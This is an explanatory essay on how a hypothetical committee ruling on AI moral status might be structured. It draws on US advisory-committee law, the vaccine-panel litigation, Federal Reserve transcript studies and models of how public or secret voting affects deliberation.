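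A classification body might be able to use the adjudication exemption to deliberate in private, because it would rule on one AI system at a time. If a department head appointed its members without Senate confirmation, the body would probably fall outside both laws. Giving an advisory committee on moral status the power to make binding decisions could leave the public with less right to observe its meetings, unless Congress wrote new rules at the same time.

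### Why committees closed 71 percent of their meetings

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2015) analyzed the 7,173 meetings that committees reported for fiscal 2014. Committees closed 71.1 percent of them completely, partly closed 6 percent, and opened 23 percent. On a first reading, these figures suggest that the open-meeting rule had largely failed.

Grant-review committees and special-emphasis panels held most of the closed meetings. Grant-review committees regularly judge applications for research money, while special-emphasis panels, many of them at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), judge particular batches of applications. Both close nearly every session because they discuss unpublished research plans and the merits of named scientists.

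| Type of committee | Meetings in fiscal 2014 | Share fully closed |
|---|---|---|
| Grant-review committees | 2,862 | 97.6% |
| Special-emphasis panels | 2,036 | 99.7% |
| All other committees | 2,308 | 12.1% |
| Total | 7,173 | 71.1% |

The first three rows add up to slightly more than the total. The paper reports 2,308 remaining meetings, but its breakdown by committee type implies 2,275. About 5,100 meetings were closed, and the two kinds of grant panel held roughly 4,820 of them. The other committees closed about 280 meetings, or 12 percent of their total on either count.

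An advisory committee on AI moral status would be more like the committees in the third row, which advise on science and policy, so 12 percent is the better first estimate of how often it would meet in private. The figure could well be higher, because few of those committees depend as heavily on one company's confidential files as a moral-status committee would.

The count also has limits. Agencies enter the data themselves and don't have to report subcommittee meetings, and the Congressional Research Service did not check the figures. The count doesn't show how much the public missed, since a committee could hold three open sessions on routine matters and close the only important one.

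The figures are more than a decade old, but the main reason for the closures has persisted. NIH officials told GAO that the agency holds about 2,500 peer-review meetings a year, and GAO accepted that NIH need not post the minutes online, because staff would first have to remove exempt information from all of them. Anyone who cites a recent total for closed FACA meetings should still subtract the grant panel meetings.

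### Work that happens before the meeting

FACA's rules generally don't apply to a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee instead of directly to an official. The parent committee's agency has to approve the subcommittee, but the public has no right to attend its meetings, and its membership doesn't have to be fairly balanced. An agency can choose to apply FACA's rules anyway.

Subcommittees can have a lot of influence. At the vaccine committee, subcommittees called workgroups study the research and draft the recommendations that the full committee votes on. In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed the representatives of medical organizations from these workgroups, calling the organizations special interest groups. Although different people then prepared the full committee's public sessions, the sessions would have looked the same to anyone watching.

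Members of the full committee can also work in private. Under GSA's 2001 rule, a gathering of two or more members does not count as a meeting if they only collect information, analyze issues or draft position papers for the committee to discuss. Critics have worried that members could use this exception to settle matters by email. In 2011 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, proposed letting committees deliberate over longer periods in a moderated online forum that the public could read. Congress had not adopted the idea by late 2023.

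GSA's 2001 rule limited the subcommittee exemption by requiring a subcommittee to meet in public if its parent committee intended to adopt its recommendation without further deliberation. But a parent committee can deliberate and still depend heavily on what the subcommittee gives it. Suppose a moral-status committee asks five of its members to assess whether a chatbot has stable preferences. They meet privately for three months and return with two possible findings, "no evidence" and "insufficient evidence." If one member had argued that the evidence was fairly strong, the full committee could debate at length in public without the audience learning of that argument.

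### A developer's employee as a member

Suppose also that one of the five works for the chatbot's developer. FACA does not forbid this. Agencies often want people from industry on a committee, and the balance requirement may be a reason to include them. How much the public learns about such a member depends on the category the agency appoints them under.

If the agency wants the employee's own expertise, it can appoint them as a special government employee. People in this temporary federal position must follow some of the government's ethics and financial disclosure rules. The agency would then know about the employee's shares in the company and might have to exclude the employee from the case.

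If the agency wants the developer's point of view, it can appoint the same person as a "representative." Representatives don't have to disclose their finances, because the agency has chosen them to speak for an interest. In fiscal 2014, 9,770 members, or 14.3 percent of the total, were representatives. Half of all members that year were grant reviewers at NIH, and excluding them raises the share to about 29 percent.

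The exemption has some logic, since everyone involved knows that the developer's representative speaks for the developer. But a financial form could also show what the representative personally stands to lose. An employee with several million dollars in company shares might speak less freely about a product's moral status than a colleague on a fixed salary. The representative might also own shares in a rival whose product the committee will consider next.

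Together, FACA's subcommittee and disclosure exemptions could allow a representative to help draft the key finding on their own employer's chatbot in a private subcommittee, without publicly disclosing any financial interest. A statute for a moral-status committee could prevent this by requiring every member to disclose financial interests and any subcommittee that drafts findings to meet in public.

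AI systems would have no equivalent seat. GSA's definition allows representatives for organizations and for any "recognizable group of persons" with an interest in the matter, so a company or an AI welfare campaign group could have one. The system under review could have one only if the government already treated it as something like a person, which is close to the question the committee would be considering.

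### GAO's check on eleven committees

FACA's protections also depend on agencies following the rules. For its 2020 review, GAO examined eleven committees that advised the Departments of Commerce, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury. They had published timely notices for 70 of their 76 meetings and invited public comments for every open meeting. But four of the eleven had failed to renew a charter, keep minutes or decide on recommendations in an open meeting.

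The last of these failures matters most for a body that classifies AI systems. Two committees advising the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had been deciding on proposed recommendations outside open meetings, so the public could not observe the step that made their advice official. Both began making these decisions in open meetings in 2021, after GAO's report. The Census Bureau and the IRS also started publishing minutes that GAO had found missing.

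The results show that ordinary committees can miss basic requirements for reasons that may have nothing to do with capture, and that an outside audit can correct these failures fairly cheaply. Because GAO did not choose the eleven at random, the results can't establish how common such failures are across a thousand committees.

GAO also asked how committees protected themselves from the agencies they advised. Officials set a committee's agenda, supply its staff and often choose its members, so they have many chances to steer its conclusions. Some committees limited members' dealings with agency officials outside meetings. A moral-status committee would need similar protection if, for example, it advised a department that was also trying to attract AI companies. This protection would not cover private contact with the companies themselves, and FACA's open-meeting rule does not limit such contact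 either.

### Project Meridian and the question of coverage

Openness rules are of little use if a group can operate outside them. In a lawsuit filed on November 2, 2026, the plaintiffs allege that the Pentagon's Project Meridian meets in secret with contractors that have an interest in its work.

Even if the allegation is correct, the legal result could depend on how the group gives its advice. FACA doesn't cover a group made up entirely of federal officials, nor does it cover people who supply only facts or individual opinions. An agency that wanted to hear AI developers' views on moral status in private could use the same exceptions by meeting the companies separately and never asking them for a common position. The developers would have much the same chance to persuade officials as members of a formal committee, but the agency wouldn't have to publish notices, keep minutes or balance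 the membership.

Such a violation is also hard to challenge because outsiders first have to find out that the group exists. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the responsible agency to list every group it consults on AI moral status, whether or not FACA applies.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices met in public, but critics objected to its membership. On June 9, 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members. He announced the first replacements two days later and added others over the following months. The new committee then voted to weaken several recommendations, including those for COVID-19 vaccines and for hepatitis B shots for newborns.

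The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) suspended the appointments of 13 members and all votes taken by the reconstituted committee. It also suspended a separate CDC decision to recommend fewer routine childhood vaccines. The ruling was preliminary, based on Murphy's view that the plaintiffs were likely to win.

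Murphy assessed the committee's balance in light of its job. Its charter requires members to have expertise in immunization, vaccine research or related fields. The government argued that the new members all had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy accepted that many were experts in some field, but found that at most six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines. In Murphy's view, a committee made up largely of people without relevant expertise could not represent a balance of opinion among experts in the field.

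The selection process supported the same conclusion. It had traditionally taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates and a detailed review of each. Kennedy's first appointments took less than four months, even on the most generous reading of the evidence. The government did not explain why it departed from its own procedures.

Choosing a remedy was harder. The plaintiffs wanted a ban on further meetings, while the government wanted the judge to block only as many appointees as balance required. Murphy rejected both requests, reasoning that the agency should choose a lawful committee and that a court should not do so by vetoing individuals. But suspending the 13 appointments had much the same effect as a ban because it left too few members to meet.

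The government appealed that part of the ruling but not the suspension of the votes. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argued for the government that a single judge had frozen the national immunization system. At the hearing in Boston on October 6, Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy's order did not explain why the law authorized blocking the appointees, as Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*. By then the committee had canceled two meetings and had not met since the ruling. Georgetown Law's online case tracker, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*, showed no decision as of October 23, and there is no sign of one since.

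Whatever the appeals court decides, the case shows that a committee can be open to the public and still have a membership that a court finds likely to be unlawful. The right to attend had not stopped Kennedy from replacing the members, or the new members from voting. Openness still helped the plaintiffs, because Murphy used the committee's published charter and membership list to assess its expertise, and a published agenda to conclude that it was likely to vote again soon. But without a legal rule requiring balance, the plaintiffs could have done little more than observe the committee's work.

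### What balance would mean for AI moral status

That rule would be much harder to apply to a moral-status committee. A judge can check whether a member has worked on vaccines, but experts on AI consciousness disagree about whether AI systems can be conscious and about who counts as an expert. An official who wanted every AI system classed as a tool could appoint 15 distinguished neuroscientists and philosophers who all believed that only living things can be conscious. A court that looked mainly at qualifications might see nothing wrong. An official who wanted the opposite result could do the same with scholars who believed that the right computations were enough for consciousness.

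A statute could therefore name the main disagreements and require members from more than one side of each. It could also divide the power to appoint members, as the Cruz-Warnock bill does. But a list of positions could go out of date as the science changed, and politicians who disagreed on other issues might still all prefer members friendly to the industry.

The right to sue might also favor developers. The medical groups could bring their case partly because the vaccine committee's decisions directly affect doctors' work. A developer whose product faced restrictions could probably show a similar effect. A group that campaigned for AI welfare might find it harder to show that an unbalanced committee had harmed the group itself, and the AI system could not sue. Courts might then hear mostly about committees that leaned too far towards granting moral status.

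Enforcement could also halt a moral-status committee's work. If a court suspended most of its members for six months or more, earlier classifications might lapse with no new ones to replace them. As with EFSA's six-month penalty, the delay would suit developers that wanted to avoid a ruling. A statute could reduce this risk by providing for alternates, chosen in advance under the same balance rules, to serve while the courts considered the dispute.

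## What members say when they are on the record

The right to attend a meeting is worth little if members stop saying what they think once they have an audience. Political theorists have disagreed for more than two centuries about whether publicity improves argument. Economists have found an unusually good test case in the committee that sets US interest rates. In October 1993, most of its members learned that their staff had kept transcripts of debates the members had thought were private.

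### Crowded galleries and closed doors

Jeremy Bentham made the classic case for letting the public watch deliberations in *An Essay on Political Tactics*, which he drafted around 1790 with the new French assembly in mind. He thought that power brings temptation and that public supervision is the most constant restraint on it. He answered the objection that most people cannot judge public business by saying that they will judge it anyway, and will do it worse if they know less.

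In *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), the political theorist Jon Elster compared the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which met in secret in Philadelphia in 1787, with the French assembly of 1789, which debated in front of crowded galleries. Elster argued that an audience makes open self-interest embarrassing, so speakers have to present their demands as good for everyone and may have to change the demands to fit. But an audience also makes it humiliating to back down. The delegates in Philadelphia bargained more openly for their own states and found it easier to change their minds. One of them, George Mason, called the secrecy "a proper precaution" against the public misreading a half-finished plan, as Prat (2005) notes in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*.

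The political theorist Simone Chambers argued in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) that secrecy and publicity damage different parts of a good argument. Members meeting in private can rely on narrow interests they all share, while members speaking in public tend to give shallow or flattering reasons and stop testing each other's claims. A closed moral-status panel whose members have friends in the industry might accept "this would cost too much" as a reason to place an AI system in a low category. An open panel might produce speeches about human dignity or suffering machines, with no member examining the claims in them.

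For *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007), Daniel Naurin interviewed business lobbyists and compared their public and private letters to the European Commission. Their arguments were no more selfish in the private letters than in the public ones. Officials wanted to hear about the public interest, so lobbyists had to talk about it even in private. This weakens the claim that people appeal to the public interest only when they have an audience. Private lobbying can still do harm, because a developer can make a public-spirited argument that is false, and nobody outside the room will correct it.

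### Discipline, conformity and the "smart" answer

Economists who study committees distinguish two effects of being on the record. Being watched can improve deliberation by making members prepare better and argue more carefully, which is called the discipline effect. It can also harm deliberation by making them avoid dissent, doubt or unpopular views, which is called the conformity effect. Both arise because members want outsiders to think well of their abilities, a motive economists call a career concern.

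Prat showed that conformity can ruin advice even when the adviser has no stake in the decision. The argument depends on whether the client sees the adviser's recommendation or only the outcome. In a simplified version of Prat's example, an adviser predicts whether a storm is coming, and storms and calm days are equally likely. Half of all advisers are able, which means they always recognize a coming storm but are right only half the time before a calm day. The other advisers always guess.

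Suppose the client sees both the forecast and the weather, and believes that advisers report honestly. The client would then estimate the chance that the adviser is able as follows.

| | Storm comes | Day is calm |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser said "storm" | 67% | 50% |
| Adviser said "calm" | 0% | 50% |

Saying "storm" never makes the adviser look worse and sometimes makes the adviser look better. Every adviser therefore has a reason to say "storm" regardless of the evidence, and the advice is right only half the time. If the client could see only whether the forecast was correct, the adviser would do best to forecast honestly, and the forecast would be right 62.5 percent of the time.

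In Prat's terms, "storm" is the smart answer, meaning the one that able people are more likely to give, whether or not it is correct. On AI moral status, the smart answer would probably depend on the audience. Skeptical neuroscientists may take "not sentient" as a sign that a member hasn't been fooled by a fluent chatbot, while researchers who work on AI welfare may find the same answer complacent. Conformity could therefore push a classification body in either direction.

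Some members would care more about looking loyal than looking able. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) summarizes a model by David Stasavage in which committee members represent particular groups and want those groups to trust them. When such members debate in public, they may posture by proposing whatever their own side most wants. A developer's representative and an AI welfare campaigner might then disagree loudly on the record while each conforms to the group they represent.

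### Three positive tests and no finding

Conformity is most harmful when each member has only part of the evidence. Suppose three experts on a classification body each start with a 20 percent probability that a system is sentient. Each runs an independent test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, whether or not the system is sentient. All three tests come back positive.

An expert who knows only one of the results should revise the estimate like this:

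(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37 percent

Sentience is now more plausible but still less likely than not. An expert who argues for it in public would be defending a view that is probably wrong, so one who worries about their reputation stays silent. If all three experts reason this way, the body stays at 20 percent.

If they had shared their results, each positive test would have multiplied the odds of sentience by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The starting odds are 1 to 4, so three positive tests give

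1/4 × (7/3)³ = 343/108, or a probability of about 76 percent.

Members had evidence for a finding of sentience, but it went unused because they did not share it. Even one member's silence can greatly distort the estimate. If two experts report positive results, the probability of sentience should be about 58 percent. But if their colleagues read a third expert's silence as a negative result, it will cancel one of the positives and the estimate will fall back to 37 percent.

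The loss from silence also depends on how much evidence the body requires. If it calls a system sentient only when sentience is more likely than not, it needs three positive tests, and sharing results would let it identify about 34 percent of sentient systems. If it grants protection at a 30 percent probability of sentience, two positive tests and one negative are enough. Sharing would then let it identify 78 percent of sentient systems, but it would also wrongly protect 22 percent of non-sentient ones. If everyone stays silent, the body identifies no sentient systems under either rule.

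Real tests of one model would share some flaws, so three positive results would justify less confidence than if the tests were independent. A public docket would also solve the problem as described, because it would contain the results whatever the experts said. Conformity would mainly suppress judgments that never reach a file, such as a member's private suspicion that everyone is misreading a test.

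### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any time. Staff had taped the closed meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the recordings weren't kept. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts of the old meetings still existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, and members could expect whatever they said from then on to be published in the same way.

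Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements." Hansen, McMahon and Prat tested this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2017) by comparing four years of transcripts from before the discovery with four years from after it. The discovery made a good natural experiment because it surprised most members and the committee had not chosen more openness in response to problems with its own debates.

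Hansen and colleagues analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members presented prepared views of the economy, which gave them a chance to show how hard they had worked. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, which made it easier to see whether they conformed. Hansen and colleagues counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a program that sorts vocabulary into 40 topics, such as inflation or trade, to measure what each member talked about.

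A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead because the economy changed over those eight years and the Fed began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with experienced ones in the same meetings. Career concerns should affect newer members more, since they have more of a reputation to build, while economic changes and transcript editing affect both groups.

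| Measure | Average change for all members | Extra change for a newcomer, compared with a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Time on data topics, economic discussion | No clear change | +24% |
| Numbers cited, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Words, policy discussion | +30% | No clear difference |
| Statements, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
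| Questions, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting, policy discussion | No clear change | +3.5% |

The percentages are relative to the average before November 1993. Newcomers brought more data to the meeting and raised a wider range of topics in their prepared remarks, as the discipline effect predicts. Once Greenspan had stated a position, they spoke less often, asked far fewer questions and kept to fewer topics, as the conformity effect predicts. The lost exchanges probably mattered. *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes* (Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran, 2025) finds from the committee's transcripts that members learn from one another during a meeting.

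Hansen and colleagues compared the two effects by measuring influence roughly as search engines rank web pages. A member scored highly if others, especially influential members, later took up topics that the member had raised. After 1993, newcomers' influence on the next meeting's policy discussion rose relative to that of their experienced colleagues, by 0.8 to 5.5 percent depending on the measure of similarity. Their influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6 to 12.4 percent. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline outweighed conformity, because newcomers said less in the policy debate but their remarks apparently contained more information.

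That conclusion is plausible but less secure than the natural experiment. Influence over topics doesn't show that anyone made better decisions, and Hansen and colleagues say their finding alone doesn't imply that monetary policy improved. They also repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' extra use of numbers in the economic discussion was almost the same size in this test, at 47.5 percent, although the estimate was too noisy to count as a real effect. The false date produced a change in the opposite direction in the policy discussion, so the evidence of discipline is stronger there.

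The evidence on dissent is also fragile. It comes from a statistical estimate of how likely each member was to disagree, based on the topics the member discussed. When Hansen and colleagues instead used dissents that a researcher identified by reading the transcripts, the difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer statistically significant. The drop in questions and statements is better evidence that newcomers withdrew from the debate.

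The reform in the Fed study was also much milder than opening meetings to the public. FOMC meetings stayed closed, and outsiders could not read members' words for five years. A member might worry about a future employer or a historian, but not about immediate protests. If a classification body broadcast its deliberations live, users, campaigners and developers could respond to a stray remark while the case was still open. The Fed study contains no evidence about that kind of pressure.

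### Fewer dissents, at least for a while

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage 2008) had already used the same event to study disagreement. Ellen Meade read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal, wanted a lower rate or wanted a higher one. She found much more disagreement in what members said than in how they voted. The paper concluded that members became less willing to voice dissent after the Fed decided to publish the transcripts. An earlier version (Meade and Stasavage 2004) reported that publication had changed members' incentives to voice dissent on both short-term interest rates and the likely direction of future policy.

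Hansen and colleagues criticize this comparison because it attributes any change in the average after 1993 to publication. The two studies still agree on the direction of the effect, but they differ on whether the loss of dissent was the main result or was outweighed by a benefit.

Dissents in formal votes fell more sharply, but only among governors. Calomiris and Mamaysky (2020), in *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*, cite counts by Daniel Thornton and David Wheelock. Governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four times after 1993, a fall from about 5.5 dissents a year to one every five years. Regional presidents' dissents fell from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. Calomiris and Mamaysky think governors settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, which would be easy because they work in the same buildings.

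The transcripts can't explain all of this. The Fed already published members' votes before 1993, so the new policy only added their arguments to the public record. Greenspan also ran the committee under a strong norm of consensus. And governors can still dissent when they feel strongly enough, as two did at one meeting in July 2025 under the same transcript policy.

Studies also differ on who reacted most. Calomiris and Mamaysky cite research by San Cannon which found that governors changed how they spoke more than presidents did. Hansen and colleagues got stronger results when they left out every governor except Greenspan. Both findings could be true, because Cannon compared governors with presidents, while Hansen and colleagues were then mostly comparing newer presidents with older ones. For a classification body, the difference suggests that where members work may matter as well as what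 the public can read, since members who share a building with the chair have more chances to agree before the meeting.

### Meetings before the meeting

Swank and colleagues modeled how this happens. In their model, a committee of three starts out skeptical of some change. Competent members judge the situation correctly and therefore agree, so visible disagreement makes the committee look incompetent. If the committee has to publish a transcript, members settle their differences over lunch or in a colleague's office, then agree on the record.

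When all the members attend the pre-meeting, the decision is no better and the committee no more accountable to the public than under a closed process, despite the transcript. When only some attend, the committee may settle its decision with less information. Outsiders would learn a little more about who held which view, but Swank and colleagues find that the overall result is typically worse than with a closed meeting. Using Meade's data and anecdotal evidence, they found the model's main predictions broadly consistent with what the Fed did after 1993.

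Closed meetings also carry a danger in their model. Suppose a change is justified only if all three members have favorable evidence. Outsiders who see the change but not the debate will infer that all three agreed, and will think better of them. If half of all potential members are competent, then by the model's formulas the public will put the chance that each member is competent at 64 percent after a change and 46 percent after a decision against one. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes approve the change when only two of them have favorable evidence.

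The three experts with their sentience tests are in almost the same position, because sentience is more likely than not only if all three tests are positive. If two were positive and one negative, experts deliberating in private might hide their doubts and declare the system sentient, even though the probability of sentience would be 37 percent. Private deliberation could therefore encourage overconfident findings as well as honest discussion.

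The Government in the Sunshine Act, which covers roughly 70 US agencies, offers more direct, though weaker, evidence about live audiences. The Act applies only when enough members are present to take official action. It does not cover smaller conversations or notational voting, in which members decide by exchanging written documents.

Eight years after the Act passed, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) concluded in *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984) that members had become reluctant to discuss some important matters in meetings. At some agencies, they talked one-on-one, sent messages through staff, and wrote memoranda instead. ACUS thought this weakened the members as a group and gave more power to staff and the chair. If members of a classification body reacted the same way, the staff who carried their messages might have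 more say than they did, even if a statute had carefully balanced the members between rival theories of consciousness.

The practice was still common thirty years later. In a survey for a 2014 review, ACUS found that 14 of 32 agencies settled more than three-quarters of their business by notational voting. The problem is worst at agencies with only three members, because any substantive discussion between two of them legally counts as a meeting.

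Much of the testimony about scripted meetings concerns the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In InternetNews' *The toxic effect of the Sunshine Act*, former commissioner Kathleen Abernathy calls the Act one of the biggest barriers to dialogue among commissioners, and a former government telecommunications official says the public meetings have become highly scripted. In a post on the FCC website, a commissioner describes the meetings as summaries of decisions already made, followed by a vote.

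The commission voted on drafts that the public had not seen and let staff edit them afterwards, so the vote didn't always settle the text. Someone could watch the whole meeting and still not know exactly what the commission had approved. In *Delays in Release of FCC Orders Illustrate Transparency Issues* (Technology Policy Institute, 2015), Scott Wallsten found publication delays that suggested substantive changes after the vote.

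But the FCC's early experience makes it hard to blame all of this on the Act. A former staff member who arrived in 1979, after the Act took effect, recalls in a post for the advocacy group Public Knowledge that the commission then met almost every week. It once debated a single decision in public for four and a half hours, while commissioners questioned staff and adjusted it as they went. The chair loved debate. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that an open meeting can be a working session if the chair wants one.

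Most of the other evidence is also testimony, much of it from officials whom the Act constrains. ACUS acknowledged in 1984 that there was no accepted way to measure whether decisions had become better or worse. Its 2014 survey had no baseline from before the Act, and counting matters doesn't distinguish routine business from important decisions. Officials said in the 2014 review that they were frustrated but could generally do their work. There is fairly good evidence that some discussion moved out of public view, but only weak evidence that decisions suffered.

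A trial proposed in 1995 could have provided better evidence. A special ACUS committee suggested letting members meet privately for five to seven years if they published a detailed summary within five days and their agencies stopped using notational voting for important substantive matters. Editor & Publisher's *Revamping Of Federal Sunshine Act Halted* reported that the American Society of Newspaper Editors objected that it was too early to give up on the Sunshine Act. ACUS closed temporarily before its full assembly could consider the plan. The committee's chair, Randolph May, was still calling for a trial in The Regulatory Review's *The Sunshine Act and Transparency at the FCC* (2017), where he also argued that the FCC should release its drafts before voting.

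### When nobody learns the answer

Someone who reads a 1994 Fed transcript in 1999 knows what happened to inflation in between. That hindsight can make a badly prepared member look foolish or show that a lone dissenter was right. A classification body's decisions may never be tested this way, because nobody may ever establish whether a chatbot was sentient. The Fed results could therefore be too optimistic a guide. The discussion below applies them, and the models behind them, to a hypothetical body.

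Prat's model gives the clearest reason for concern. Prat wrote that "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure," and showed that the less likely a client is to learn the outcome, the stronger the client's reason not to see the recommendation. In the storm example, a client who heard the forecast but never learned the weather would put the chance that the adviser is able at 60 percent after a forecast of storm and 33 percent after a forecast of calm. An honest forecast of calm would therefore hurt the adviser's reputation, even if the day turned out calm.

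Members may also know less about their own abilities than economic forecasters, who can learn from years of checking their predictions against results. Experts on AI sentience have no comparable record, so even excellent ones may have little basis for trusting their own judgment over the majority's. Hansen and colleagues describe theories in which experts who are unsure of their skill tend to conform, while those who know they are good may exaggerate their differences. Every member of a classification body would also be new to the job at first, although some would bring strong reputations from elsewhere.

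Being on the record would probably still impose some discipline on members, because outsiders could check whether they had read the docket, quoted a study correctly, or applied the same standard to two similar models. The clearest change at the Fed was that members cited more numbers, and members of a classification body could do that without knowing the final answer. But they might do it mainly to look prepared, and readers would have no later outcome to help them tell whether the members really were.

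Before a registered test began, the body could ask each member to predict the result, such as whether the chatbot would give up rewards to avoid a task. A record of these predictions would show who understood the system's behavior, though not who was right about its moral significance, and might give a lone dissenter some credibility.

Even a future test that settled sentience might not give members the right incentives. Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* shows that letting people observe the consequences of an expert's choice can make things worse when one kind of error does more harm than the other. An expert who wants to be proved right will favor the more likely answer. If the probability of sentience is 37 percent, that answer is "not sentient," even if wrongly denying moral status to millions of copies of a system would do so much harm that the body ought to protect the system.

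## Published votes and minority opinions

A classification body could debate in private and still publish how each member voted, or debate in public and vote by secret ballot. Publishing individual votes would make it easier for outsiders to hold members to account, but also easier for a developer to check whether a member had voted as the developer asked.

### Four ways to publish a decision

Suppose a panel of seven must decide whether a chatbot has moral status, and the developer wants the answer to be no. The panel could publish its decision in four forms.

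| What the panel publishes | What the public learns | What someone who paid or threatened a member learns |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | Which side won | Whether the panel as a whole went the right way |
| Tally | How divided the panel was | The member's vote if the panel was unanimous, otherwise only a probability |
| Attributed votes | Who voted for what, and whether votes line up with financial ties | Whether the member kept the bargain |
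| Attributed votes with reasons | Which evidence and theories persuaded each member | Also how hard the member argued, and what might change a colleague's mind |

A published tally reveals more about each member's vote when the result is more lopsided. Suppose a developer has promised one member of a seven-member panel a consulting contract for voting against moral status, and the panel announces a 4–3 result in the developer's favor. If the developer knows nothing else about the votes, the chance that the member voted against moral status is 4/7, or 57 percent. The chance rises to 86 percent with a 6–1 tally and 100 percent with a 7–0 tally.

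The same applies to threats. After a 7–0 ruling, angry users know that every member supported it. After a 4–3 ruling, any member can claim to have dissented, though those who did can't prove it.

A secret ballot cannot hide how members voted if the published result is unanimous. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, found 17 unanimous results in 38 votes by drug committees advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and cite an earlier count of 27 in 50. A secret ballot would therefore have failed to hide members' votes about half the time, although they might have agreed less often if they had voted secretly. Signed dissents can also reveal how other members voted. If three members of a seven-member panel publish minority opinions under their own names, readers can tell that the other four voted with the majority.

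### Buying votes and checking the purchase

Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, shows that an outsider may be able to control a committee at no cost if it can pay a different price for decisive votes. A developer might therefore be able to control a panel of seven without buying four expensive votes.

In a hypothetical seven-member panel, each member values getting the right answer at $100,000. The developer offers each of them $110,000 for a vote against moral status if that vote is decisive, and $1,000 if it isn't. If a member's six colleagues split 3–3, the $110,000 outweighs the wrong result. If they split any other way, the member can't change the result and gains $1,000 by accepting the offer. Every member therefore gains by voting against moral status, whatever the others do. The vote is 7–0, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays only $7,000 in total.

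Real members may refuse bribes on principle, and one could report the offer. The scheme also depends on the developer knowing how each member voted. If the panel published only the result, members could take the money and vote as they liked. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) cites Dal Bó and two other papers as showing that public votes make committees more vulnerable to special interests.

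A secret ballot does not, however, deter members who share the developer's interests. A member who hopes for a consulting contract needs the developer to see the vote, so secrecy removes the temptation. But a member who owns shares in the developer gains from the ruling itself, even if nobody learns who voted for it. Urfalino and Costa, who take this distinction from Bentham, call the first case dependence and the second collusion. The FDA's 2008 conflict-of-interest rules ignored the difference and added up an expert's income from shares and contracts.

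Unless votes are published by name, the public can't check whether members' conflicts of interest are related to how they vote. In February 2005, an FDA panel narrowly backed two controversial painkillers, Bextra and Vioxx. A study for *The New York Times* then found that 10 of the 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. Because the votes were public, anyone could check how those ten had voted. CSPI (2024), a US public-health advocacy group, cites a 2006 study by its executive director that found a "small" relationship between some conflicts of interest and members' votes.

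### Reputation under a secret ballot

Committee members may vote differently in secret even when nobody tries to bribe them, because they care how able they look. *Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) models such members. In the model, when outsiders see only the decision, they judge each member by it, and members vote more often for the outcome the voting rule favors. For example, they become more likely to vote against a reform that needs a supermajority. When individual votes are public, this effect disappears and the committee accepts reforms more often.

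Suppose the panel needs five votes out of seven to recognize moral status, and each member independently has a 50 percent chance of voting in favor. The panel would recognize it 23 percent of the time, but only 15 percent of the time if secrecy lowered each member's chance to 45 percent. The five-point drop is invented, but the example shows how a supermajority rule can magnify a slight reluctance. A rule that required five votes to deny moral status would have the opposite effect.

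Levy concludes that, with the right voting rule, a secret procedure may lead to better decisions than an open one. Members also show off when they vote openly, by voting too often against the answer that everyone expects.

Mattozzi and Nakaguma's model adds bias and abstention. Competent members know the right answer, and a public vote pushes them to give it even when they would prefer another. Incompetent members would do best to abstain, but abstaining in public looks weak, so they guess or follow their biases. Public votes therefore work better than secret votes when biases are large, but worse when they are small. Laboratory experiments mostly supported these predictions. However, the model assumes that outsiders eventually learn the right answer, and if they didn't, a competent but biased member would have much less to fear from a public vote.

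### How the FDA changed its voting

Until mid-2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud in turn and explained their votes as they cast them. At a 1999 meeting on Vioxx, the first member the chair called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one."

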